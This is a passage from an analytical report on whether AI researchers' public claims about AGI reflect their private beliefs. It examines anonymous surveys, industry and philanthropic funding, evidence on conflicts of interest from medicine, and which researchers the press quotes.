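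O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers in universities, companies and the public sector to have different worries about AI, partly because their incentives differ. They asked each respondent to name their biggest worry about AI and sorted the answers into 51 categories. Hype was the main worry of 7% of company researchers and 4% of university researchers. Based on incentives alone, one would expect the opposite, since companies profit from hype.

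This result is even odder because only 2% of those who considered AGI inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 10% of those who didn't. If company researchers were much more likely to consider AGI inevitable, they should have named hype less often. So either they weren't, or something about working in a company made them worry about hype anyway. Perhaps they see the marketing up close or deal with customers who believed it.

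This doesn't rule out an incentive effect on public statements. A company researcher who hears her employer exaggerate, and doesn't feel free to object, might be especially likely to complain on an anonymous form. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that working for a company makes researchers sincerely believe the hype. "Hype" was also a broad category. One of its sample answers was "People overhype it or else see it as an evil", so some company researchers may have been complaining about people who fear AI too much. That would fit the finding that company researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

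The difference is small, and O'Donovan and colleagues compared many categories of worry across several groups, so a few differences would appear by chance. They report that this one is very unlikely to be chance, with a p-value of 0.00002. They give the same p-value for two other comparisons with different percentages, which may be an error. They also conclude that researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it, as the certainty trough predicts. But the article's comparisons are by gender, employer and attitude, and none shows whether people who build models are less certain than people who manage or sell them.

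Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a clearer divide between company and university researchers. They interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Berkeley and Princeton. The academics were more sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively. But 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so people in both groups probably shared that concern. With so few people, chosen for their prominence, the interviews can't show how large the divide is in the whole field. They also can't show how much of it comes from incentives and how much from what company researchers learn by working with unreleased models.

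Everyone in these samples chose to work on AI, so comparing researchers at companies with those at universities misses a bias that both groups might share. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. The experts may be more optimistic because they know more about AI, or they may have entered the field because they already thought AI would do good.

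### Doubting scaling while expecting AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 researchers for a report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. By the time Salvaggio wrote about the results in March 2025, people were already citing them in arguments.

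Together with the 2022 survey, this is fairly good evidence that academics who dismiss scaling in public believe what they say. A large majority of researchers agreed with LeCun and Marcus when they were not being quoted by name. One survey asked about solving problems in NLP and the other about AGI, which is a higher bar, but opinion leaned heavily the same way in both.

Salvaggio went further and cited the 76% as a reason to think AGI is unlikely in the near term. That doesn't follow, because the respondents were judging whether scaling would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher might think that scaling will fail but that a new method will succeed within five years.

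Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports a survey of 103 AI researchers that the online publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Yet 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

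Of the 103 people surveyed, 68 thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough. Those counts add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. A journalist could truthfully report either that two-thirds of researchers expect AGI within five years or that most think current methods aren't enough. A university's press office would probably choose a different finding to report than a company's would.

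These figures are very recent, but they come from only 103 people, and those who think AI is moving fast may have been more likely to respond. The figures don't establish that most of the field now makes near-term AGI claims. Opinions from 2022 or 2024 may also be out of date, because AI systems have improved so much since then.

### When researchers expect it

AI Impacts, the group that compared public predictions with surveys around 2015, has run the longest series of surveys on when advanced AI will arrive. Katja Grace led its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

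*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article in Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts collected its latest survey responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

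The largest shift in forecasts, twelve years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared and the field drew much more money and press coverage. Some academics began to talk about AGI more seriously at the same time. Much of that change in public statements was probably sincere rather than a response to money and publicity, because researchers also gave earlier dates on survey forms, where no reporter could reward them for it. The excitement around ChatGPT may still have helped to produce the new beliefs.

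When people gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, that date was eighteen years away, so the forecast isn't a near-term claim. But it leaves room for a substantial chance of earlier arrival. A professor who privately held that view could honestly tell one reporter that AGI might come within ten years and another that it probably wouldn't.

The survey also asked when all occupations could be automated, and the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for all tasks. A job consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people ought to be able to do every job, and AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers differ. Either date could be used to compare a scientist's public forecast with the private opinion of the field. A forecast of 2045 looks typical against the date for tasks and very early against the date for occupations. Claims that incentives have moved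 a researcher's forecast by five or ten years are therefore difficult to test, because the benchmark changes by more than fifty years depending on the question.

These surveys are much better evidence of whether professors mean what they say than of whether company researchers do, even though sceptics most often accuse people at the leading AI companies of hype. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from those companies, because they now publish less at the venues where it looked for names. Only 22% of respondents to the 2022 NLP survey worked in industry, and 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

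The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts. It also surveys superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions on other subjects, whose careers generally depend less on AI. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. This fits the suspicion that executives exaggerate, but a selection effect or better information among executives could produce the same gap.

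The institute also reported in 2026 that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert appeared to be underestimating progress. If so, researchers who play down AGI may be sincerely mistaken, along with most of their colleagues.

The experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 survey of the panel, a quarter gave about an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematics problem with a $1 million prize) by 2040, and another quarter gave only a 30% chance. Two experts can therefore flatly contradict each other in a newspaper while both saying what they believe.

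The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers that experts and superforecasters gave from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts gave a median probability of 62% that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%. If the experts were exaggerating this risk to attract money or attention, their estimate should have been higher than that of the superforecasters, who have less to gain. However, the question was about serious accidents and attacks, which don't require AGI.

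### The argument over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues think the way AI Impacts framed its 2023 survey undermines the value of its findings. The survey asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In their view, this question treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

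AI Impacts has received funding from Effective Altruism Funds, part of a movement whose backers have also supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect this influenced the framing of the survey questions. One critic quoted in the article, van Erven, calls ideas about existential risk a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems.

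Grace answered in the same article that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She didn't want this to crowd out every other question, but thought there should "definitely" be at least one survey about it. In the *FAQ* she wrote for AI Impacts in October 2025, she added that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was. She argued in part that the invitations were vague about the subject, which should have made it harder for people worried about extinction to self-select into the survey.

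AI Impacts has a reasonable defense against the charge that it hides disagreement, and readers who think the field agrees have probably read only the headline. In its latest survey, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29% preferred the current pace and 34% wanted it slower. Respondents were also split about evenly on whether the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power was at least 10%.

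The low response rate is a more serious problem. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results. A reader on a forum objected that only 15% of those invited had responded and that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. A small difference in willingness to reply can change the results considerably. Suppose AI Impacts writes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are worried. If 45 of the worried researchers and 55 of the other 700 reply, the response rate is 10% and 45% of the respondents are worried, compared with 30% of those invited. Vague invitations reduce this risk, but a researcher may recognise the survey from earlier years.

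The same arithmetic applies to the UCL team's survey, which had an even lower response rate. The team acknowledges that people who like answering such questions aren't perfectly representative of AI researchers.

They emphasise that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, and take this as evidence that the risk gets too much attention. But someone can think AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. So the two surveys don't contradict each other, as Portfolio also points out.

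The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They put existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control of AI (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. These add up to 12%, which would be more than any single category in their list, though the true total may be lower because some answers belonged to more than one category. One could also merge malicious use with misuse and get about 20%, so honest ways of sorting the same answers can produce different headlines.

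The UCL team work in a department that studies the relationship between science and society, and they conclude that researchers and the public need new forms of dialogue, some of which people in such departments would probably organise. Critics make the same kind of argument about AI Impacts, and it proves equally little in both cases. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and his wife Wendy supported the NLP survey, as did Apple and the NSF. Yet most respondents thought companies had too much influence, which isn't what one would expect if Apple's money had shaped the survey. Cybernews needs readers, and a survey in which a fifth of researchers say AGI is already here would probably attract them.

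The wording problem isn't limited to groups that worry about extinction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objects to how the institute worded and presented a question about scenarios for AI progress. It adds that in a survey the institute published in 2023, a change of wording altered respondents' estimates of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Few people already have an estimate in mind for such questions, so their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Forecasts of AGI are probably less sensitive to wording than that, but the gap between 2042 and 2098 suggests that the effect is still large.

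### Private answers and public statements

None of these surveys links a person's private answers to that person's public statements. The survey teams promise or imply confidentiality, which is why the answers are useful. Anyone using the answers as a benchmark therefore has to compare two groups, the researchers who replied to a survey and those who appear in the news.

The views of researchers quoted in the press could differ from those of researchers in general entirely because of who talks to reporters. If half of 1,000 professors think AGI is inevitable but 15 of the 20 who give interviews think it isn't, newspaper readers will get the impression that three-quarters of the field is sceptical, even though all 20 may have told the truth.

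A match wouldn't prove that everyone was sincere either. Doubters who claim to believe and believers who claim to doubt can cancel each other out in the totals, as the 84 on each side did in the invented survey of companies and universities.

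## Funding records and the measured influence of money

Unlike anonymous surveys, funding records usually include names and dates. A professor's website may list a Google award and its year, and many agencies publish the date and amount of every grant. A patient researcher could compare what a professor said about AGI before and after receiving the money, but apparently nobody has. The existing records cover AI research in general, and the best measurements of how payment affects scientists' conclusions come from medicine.

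### Who pays

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received funding from large technology companies. They found that 77 had received a grant or award from such a company and 72 apparently hadn't. The other 118 didn't publish enough information to tell. Company funding had therefore gone to 52% of the 149 professors whose funding could be determined. The share for all 267 could be from 29% to 73%, depending on how many of the other 118 had received it.

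When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and graduate scholarships, the share with a known tie rose to 84%. It was 97% (32 of 33) among professors who had published on the ethics of AI. This measure counts even a summer internship twenty years ago as a tie. The share who had received direct grants or awards was 58% both for the ethicists and for all the AI professors in the sample, so companies don't seem to have favoured ethicists.

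Company money was also common in language research. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) picked one author at random from each paper at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and looked up 681 of them. Of the professors with information online, 66% had received company funding at some point. The figure was 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. Among students, 74% had won a company scholarship or done an internship. If company money strongly affects what professors say about AGI, American and European professors should say different things about it, though they could differ for many other reasons.

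Estimates of industry's presence in research depend heavily on which companies are counted. Abdalla and colleagues found that 14% of natural language processing papers in 2022 had an author from one of the 100 largest listed technology companies, up from 5% in 2017. Bosten and Kleinberg put the 2022 figure at 36% because they counted authors from any company. Abdalla and colleagues took their list from a stock exchange, so it could miss private companies relevant to AGI, such as OpenAI.

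Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted the funders named in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%, while the rest named no funder. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. These figures are a lower bound, because a paper by Google employees may name no funder if their salaries paid for the work. The 51% also combines government agencies with philanthropies that worry about extinction, so it doesn't show how much money came from funders with a particular view of AGI.

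Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023 that companies increasingly dominated the computing power, data and skilled people that AI research needs (summarised in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*). They reported that almost 70% of new American PhDs in AI went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. But universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, while companies produced 11.5%. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

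Stanford HAI also estimates that American public spending on AI contracts and grants totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, while private investment was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. The comparison is a poor guide to academic budgets, because most of the private money does not go to professors and some of the public money buys finished products. It does help explain why a professor who wants to study large models might build a relationship with a company.

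*AGI Hype*, a forum post that describes the industry's talk of AGI as marketing and fundraising, recommends academics as a "large and reliable expert body outside of the Silicon Valley". Many academics have closer ties to Silicon Valley than the post implies, but a record of company funding does not show what the company wanted them to say.

### Which message earns the money

One theory is that companies want everyone to talk about AGI. *AGI Hype* argues this by comparing possible futures. If lawmakers prepare for AGI and it never arrives, companies can sell ordinary AI under loose rules on copyright, transparency and market power. If lawmakers concentrate on ordinary AI instead, stricter rules will cost the companies money. If AGI does arrive, nobody can say what happens to profits. On this reasoning, a company has reason to fund a professor who warns about AGI, because the warning draws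 attention away from rules that would hurt the company now. *AGI Hype* concedes that nobody can produce evidence of the companies' intentions.

The theory fits some companies poorly. It implies that the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would have gained from warning about human extinction, but in 2023 and 2024 they mostly played down the danger or didn't mention it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he wasn't worried about AGI arriving soon. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and IBM were among the biggest sources of the grants that Abdalla and colleagues traced.

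Even one company's preferred view may be unclear. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta was aiming for general intelligence, while LeCun, his chief AI scientist, was telling audiences that language models wouldn't lead to it. A professor who hoped to please Meta could have agreed with either man. Professors with joint appointments have a clearer interest if they hold shares in the company, because a forecast that raises its value also makes them wealthier.

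Philanthropists who fund research on AI risk have more definite opinions. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to help start a centre at Berkeley led by AI researcher Stuart Russell. In February 2025 it invited proposals for roughly $40 million of technical research on AI safety.

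The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in 2015, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk. In 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. It published the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so anyone who now applies for its funding knows its position on AI development.

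Such funders sometimes pay for disagreement too. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest for arguments that might change its mind about AI, and gave out $225,000. One of the top prizes went to economists who argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected AI to transform the economy soon. Other winning essays argued that particular routes to catastrophe were unlikely. But a one-off prize can't support a laboratory, so a researcher who needs to pay three students for five years will look at which proposals win ordinary grants.

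Public agencies tend to fund research that promises nearer and narrower results. In July 2025 the NSF announced $100 million for a group of national AI institutes, with contributions from the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel. The institutes' topics included mental health and the discovery of new materials. Applicants in these areas have to explain how their research would help patients or chemists, and predicting AGI by 2030 would add little to their case.

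Some governments do pay for work on more distant risks. Also in July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. A researcher with a grant from that fund receives government, company and charitable money at once, so it would be hard to say which funder's opinion she has an incentive to share.

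Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is publicly backed. Because the institute is named for general AI, its director would find it very hard to say publicly that the idea is confused or that general AI can't be built. But Zhu has also been a prominent critic of the belief that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and he argues for systems that learn many tasks from little data. The institute's staff have a reason to call AGI achievable, and perhaps a reason to say that Zhu's rivals won't achieve it.

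Sorting researchers into "company-funded" and "independent" is therefore inadequate. A study of funding would have to predict which public statement each grant rewards before looking at what the recipient said.

### Sponsored trials and sponsored opinions

Bosten and Kleinberg take their warning about company influence largely from medicine, where researchers have measured it for decades. Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues combined many of those measurements in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

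Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The usual checks on trial quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, didn't explain the difference. A sponsor can influence the result in ways those checks don't cover, such as testing its drug against a weak dose of a competitor's or not publishing a disappointing trial.

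Benchmark results are more comparable to the drug trials than opinions about when AGI will arrive are, because a company can choose which tests to run on its model, which rival to compare it with and which scores to publish. The company's money could then affect what independent professors say about AGI, even if they receive none of it, by affecting the evidence they read.

Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to agree with the studies' own results. This bias in interpretation is more relevant to arguments about AGI, which leave a lot of room for it. Two researchers can accept the same benchmark score and disagree about whether it brings AGI any nearer.

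The best medical comparison may be a 1998 study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of 106 review articles on passive smoking. In a review article, researchers interpret what others have published, as a professor does when a newspaper asks about AGI. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

The gap between 94% and 13% is enormous, but it doesn't measure how far tobacco money changed anyone's opinion. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how the industry and its advisers looked for scientists who already doubted the dangers of smoking, funded them and publicised what they said. Some authors may have shifted towards the industry's view, while others would have written the same review unpaid.

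In medicine, investigators' personal financial ties matter as well as study sponsorship. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2017 study by Rosa Ahn and colleagues of 195 drug trials. When the lead investigator had financial ties to the drug's manufacturer, 78% of trials had a positive result, compared with 52% when the investigator had none. A professor's consulting fees from an AI company, or shares in one, are more like these ties than like trial sponsorship. But companies have good reason to hire investigators who pick promising drugs, which could explain some of the difference, and every trial produced data that other people could examine.

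The most direct evidence of pressure on wording in AI concerns employees. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in research papers, and scientists had to consult its policy and public relations teams before writing on certain topics. This pressure could also affect professors who write papers with Google's staff. None of this concerned AGI, and a positive tone might mean reassuring people about powerful AI instead of predicting it.

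### Promotional words and new topics

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) treats the research community as a key player in the spread of AI hype, and researchers themselves admit to overpromising in grant applications. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024), Hao Peng and colleagues measured whether promotional language in applications is associated with success. They calculated the percentage of words that were promotional, such as "unique" and "groundbreaking", in tens of thousands of applications to the NSF, the US National Institutes of Health and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark.

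Peng and colleagues found that applications with more promotional language were more likely to be funded, with up to double the chance. These applications also tended to contain more innovative ideas, and the resulting papers tended to be cited more. Applicants with better ideas may simply describe them more excitedly, so the association doesn't show how much a weak applicant would gain by adding words like "groundbreaking."

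This evidence is more relevant to AGI than the drug trials in one respect, because it concerns language. However, it covers what scientists tell reviewers in confidence about their own projects. Calling a method groundbreaking is also a different kind of claim from predicting AGI by 2030, and a public agency that likes the first may dislike the second. Researchers could repeat the study with AI grant applications, one funder at a time, and count references to human-level or general intelligence.

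In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. The National Institutes of Health regularly sets aside money for subjects it wants more research on. Myers compared the text of these calls for proposals with scientists' earlier publications to measure how far each scientist would have to move from their past work to answer a call. He then looked at how that distance and the amount on offer affected who applied. He found that getting a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic took a substantial amount of funding.

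Less money may be enough to change a scientist's public statements than to change their research topic, so Myers's finding doesn't show that scientists' opinions are hard to buy. A scientist who changes topic must learn new methods, read another literature and perhaps buy equipment, but none of that is needed to tell a reporter "ten years" instead of "thirty". Changing the statement would mainly harm the scientist's self-respect and reputation, and Myers didn't try to put a monetary value on that harm.

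His result does suggest a slower way for money to influence what researchers say. A generous grant for AI safety might persuade a few researchers to move into the field, and in a few years journalists would be calling them about AGI. By then they would have read different papers and worked with different colleagues. If their views had changed too, the grant would have contributed to that, even though nobody had asked them to say anything.

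### Funders who choose people who already agree

People who doubt that funding changes researchers' minds usually argue that funders pick people who already share their views. AI research funders, including Google and philanthropists who worry about extinction, do choose by fit, and that selection could account for any difference in opinion between researchers with different funders.

Selection may also explain some of the apparent benefits of company money. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with no acknowledged funder. Company funding may have improved the research, but companies may also have picked researchers who were already doing better work.

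The reply is a stronger defense of researchers' honesty than of the debate's balance. A funder who supports only people with one opinion gives them students, computers and time to write, and over the years they will publish more and train more successors than people with the opposite opinion. The tobacco industry understood this. Its scientists could be sincere and still leave readers thinking that the evidence was more evenly balanced than it was. AI funders may have better motives, but funding only one side has the same effect.

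Money may also affect researchers who agreed with the funder at the start, by making it harder for them to stop agreeing. Consider a professor who believes in 2020 that AGI is close, wins a large grant to prepare for it and hires eight people. If she comes to doubt it in 2024, she may hesitate to say so because eight salaries depend on the grant. If she keeps her doubts to herself, her statements from before and after the grant will match, which could be mistaken for evidence that the money had no effect. Detecting the effect would require comparing her with similar professors without grants, some of whom had changed their minds. A sceptic whose funding depends on a rival to language models faces the same difficulty when language models improve.

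### What researchers have to disclose

Readers could allow for some of this if they knew who paid whom, but AI conferences differ in what they require researchers to disclose. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, requires authors to declare both a paper's funding and related financial interests outside it. Bosten and Kleinberg reported in February 2025 that the ACL had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement, although many journals require one from the same researchers. They proposed a simple statement or checkbox at submission.

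Such rules cover manuscripts, so they miss most of what researchers say about AGI. A reporter interviewing a professor may not ask about funding, and even a careful reporter has room for only a few words of description, usually the professor's title and university. On social media and podcasts, there may be no editor to ask. Newspapers can require opinion writers to disclose their interests, but each newspaper sets its own policy and has to rely on the writer's answer.

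Journals such as *Nature* ask for declarations of interests with commentaries as well as research, but it isn't always clear which interests are relevant. Abdalla and Abdalla found 17 position papers on the ethics or social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, and ten had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to a large technology company. An old consulting job or faculty award might matter to some readers but seem too old to matter to the author. Philanthropic grants are even easier to overlook because people associate conflicts of interest with companies, but a professor whose centre would close if one foundation lost interest in AGI also has a stake in the subject.

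Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses on AI at US congressional hearings in 2025, 37% of them from industry and 15% from academia. The House of Representatives asks outside witnesses about related federal grants and payments from foreign governments, and whether they hold a position of responsibility in an organisation with an interest in the subject. These questions do not cover ordinary research gifts from American AI companies.

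Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with an adviser's help. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they could keep it secret, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Perhaps the advisers felt they had done their duty once people were warned. The effect may be weaker when professors speak publicly, because they have reputations to protect, unlike the advisers in the experiment.

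Abdalla and Abdalla would go further than disclosure and end or sharply reduce financial relationships between companies and the academics who study them. They admit that this is difficult because companies control the systems, so an academic who wants to examine one often has to deal with its owner. Unless governments forced companies to give outsiders access, a ban might remove professors' conflicts of interest but leave them with little first-hand knowledge of the models.

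### A study that matches grants to statements

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' output before and after they join a company. A similar study could test for an incentive effect on statements about AGI. It would take all first-time applicants to a particular funder and collect their dated statements about AGI, including interviews, talks, posts and testimony, from several years before they applied to several years after. People who didn't know who had received money would then classify each statement, for instance as a near-term AGI claim, a dismissal or neither.

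Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly lost is a useful way to estimate the grant's effect on what they say about AGI. Both groups wanted the money, and reviewers rated them about equally, so the main difference between them should be the grant. Suppose the share making near-term AGI claims rises from 30% to 50% among the winners and from 30% to 44% among the losers. The extra 6-point rise among the winners would be an estimate of the grant's effect. The 14-point rise common to both groups would reflect whatever affected them both, such as better AI systems.

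If 30% of the applicants who lost funding and 40% of those who won it made near-term claims, a study like this would need about 356 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The Future of Life Institute's entire 2015 round had 37 projects. Combining several funders would enlarge the sample, but this would help only if they reward the same message.

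Many researchers also say nothing in public about AGI. The study would have to treat silence as an outcome, because a grant might lead someone to speak up or to keep quiet. Applicants might adjust their statements before receiving any money, in the hope of winning a grant. Comparing winners with losers would miss this effect, because both groups would have adjusted. Detecting it would require statements from well before anyone thought of applying, and a group of similar researchers who never applied.

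Some of the data are already public. The NSF publishes its awards, Coefficient Giving has a database of its grants, and Gnewuch and Ruas have released their data on acknowledgements. But funders rarely name the applicants they reject, and no public register covers company gifts. A funder could run the study on its own records without identifying those applicants, but it might be reluctant to investigate whether its money distorts what scientists say.

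Another approach would be to study researchers who lost funding for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported work on AI risk. When FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, some researchers lost money they had been counting on. If funding had been influencing their public statements, those statements should have begun to change. ChatGPT came out nineteen days later and gave everyone in the field a reason to reconsider, so the study would have to compare these researchers with others on the same topics whose funders stayed solvent.

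## Studies and experiments on media attention

Journalists decide which researchers the public hears from. Several teams have counted whom newspapers quote about AI. Others have tested whether publicity brings scientists more citations, and whether cautious press releases get less coverage than bold ones. The counts cover AI in general, and the best experiments come from medicine and biology, so very little of this evidence is about AGI.

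### Who gets quoted

British academics who want to comment on AI in the news compete for space with companies promoting their products. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. About 33% of the sources came from industry, roughly twice the share from academia, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

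According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, the same team also argued that British coverage built up the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a loose collection of technologies that could together solve almost any problem. Readers could pick up this expectation from articles about ordinary AI products, even if no researcher had forecast AGI.

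Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, studied which AI academics get into the news. They took the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, and searched for their names in 114 major news outlets, going back to 1980. They found no mentions of 92 of the British academics and 84 of the Americans. In each country, the ten most-mentioned academics received at least 70% of the mentions. Most of them were not among the ten most-cited, who received 7.5% of the mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States.

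The 49 academics with ties to a company made up 16% of the sample but received 64.8% of all media mentions, about nine times as many per person as the rest. In a statistical model that also accounted for factors such as gender and career length, the advantage was about 35 times in Britain and 21 times in the United States. These estimates were very uncertain, so the cruder figure of nine times is probably safer.

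Companies have large press offices, which may help the professors they employ get coverage. One British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. But companies also hire professors who are already famous, so the coverage may have come before the company job. Brennen and colleagues raise both possibilities. They also say it is unclear how a company tie affects what academics say in public, and their data can't show this because they counted names rather than opinions.

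The Canadian press relied on a similarly short list of sources. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, studied newspaper articles from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed journalists who had covered AI. Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-cited critic was Stephen Hawking, a physicist, with 71 mentions. Social scientists hardly appeared. One journalist asked who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it".

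In *Freezing out* (2023), Dandurand and colleagues ask why the press conveys so little of the controversy in research on AI. They see the leading experts as spokespeople for a network of laboratories, agencies and companies that benefits from enthusiasm about AI. Many of Canada's AI scientists have held decision-making positions at an organisation that funds AI research chairs with public money, so some of the people who told newspapers that AI was promising may have helped decide which of their colleagues got funded.

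Some of the prominent commentators were outsiders to AI. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) gives a chronology of their public warnings from 2014 to 2018 that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Galanos calls these intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs "expanding experts" and follows their statements from the press into policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. The chronology doesn't measure their share of the coverage, but it does show that incentives in AI research can't explain everything newspapers printed about AI, because someone like Hawking had no AI grant or department to protect.

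### How sources change the story

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) coded 208 articles about AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles that cited only sources with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% emphasised AI's benefits, compared with 46% of those that cited sources with and without a stake, and 12% of those that cited no source with a stake. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were developing the product themselves.

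These percentages come from fairly small groups (52 articles cited only interested parties, and 41 cited none). Reporters also choose sources to suit the story, so the subject could explain much of the difference. An article about a new product will quote its makers, while one about police surveillance may not. Reporters sometimes disagreed with the people they quoted. Of the *New York Times* articles that cited only interested parties, 38% still emphasised costs, compared with 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*.

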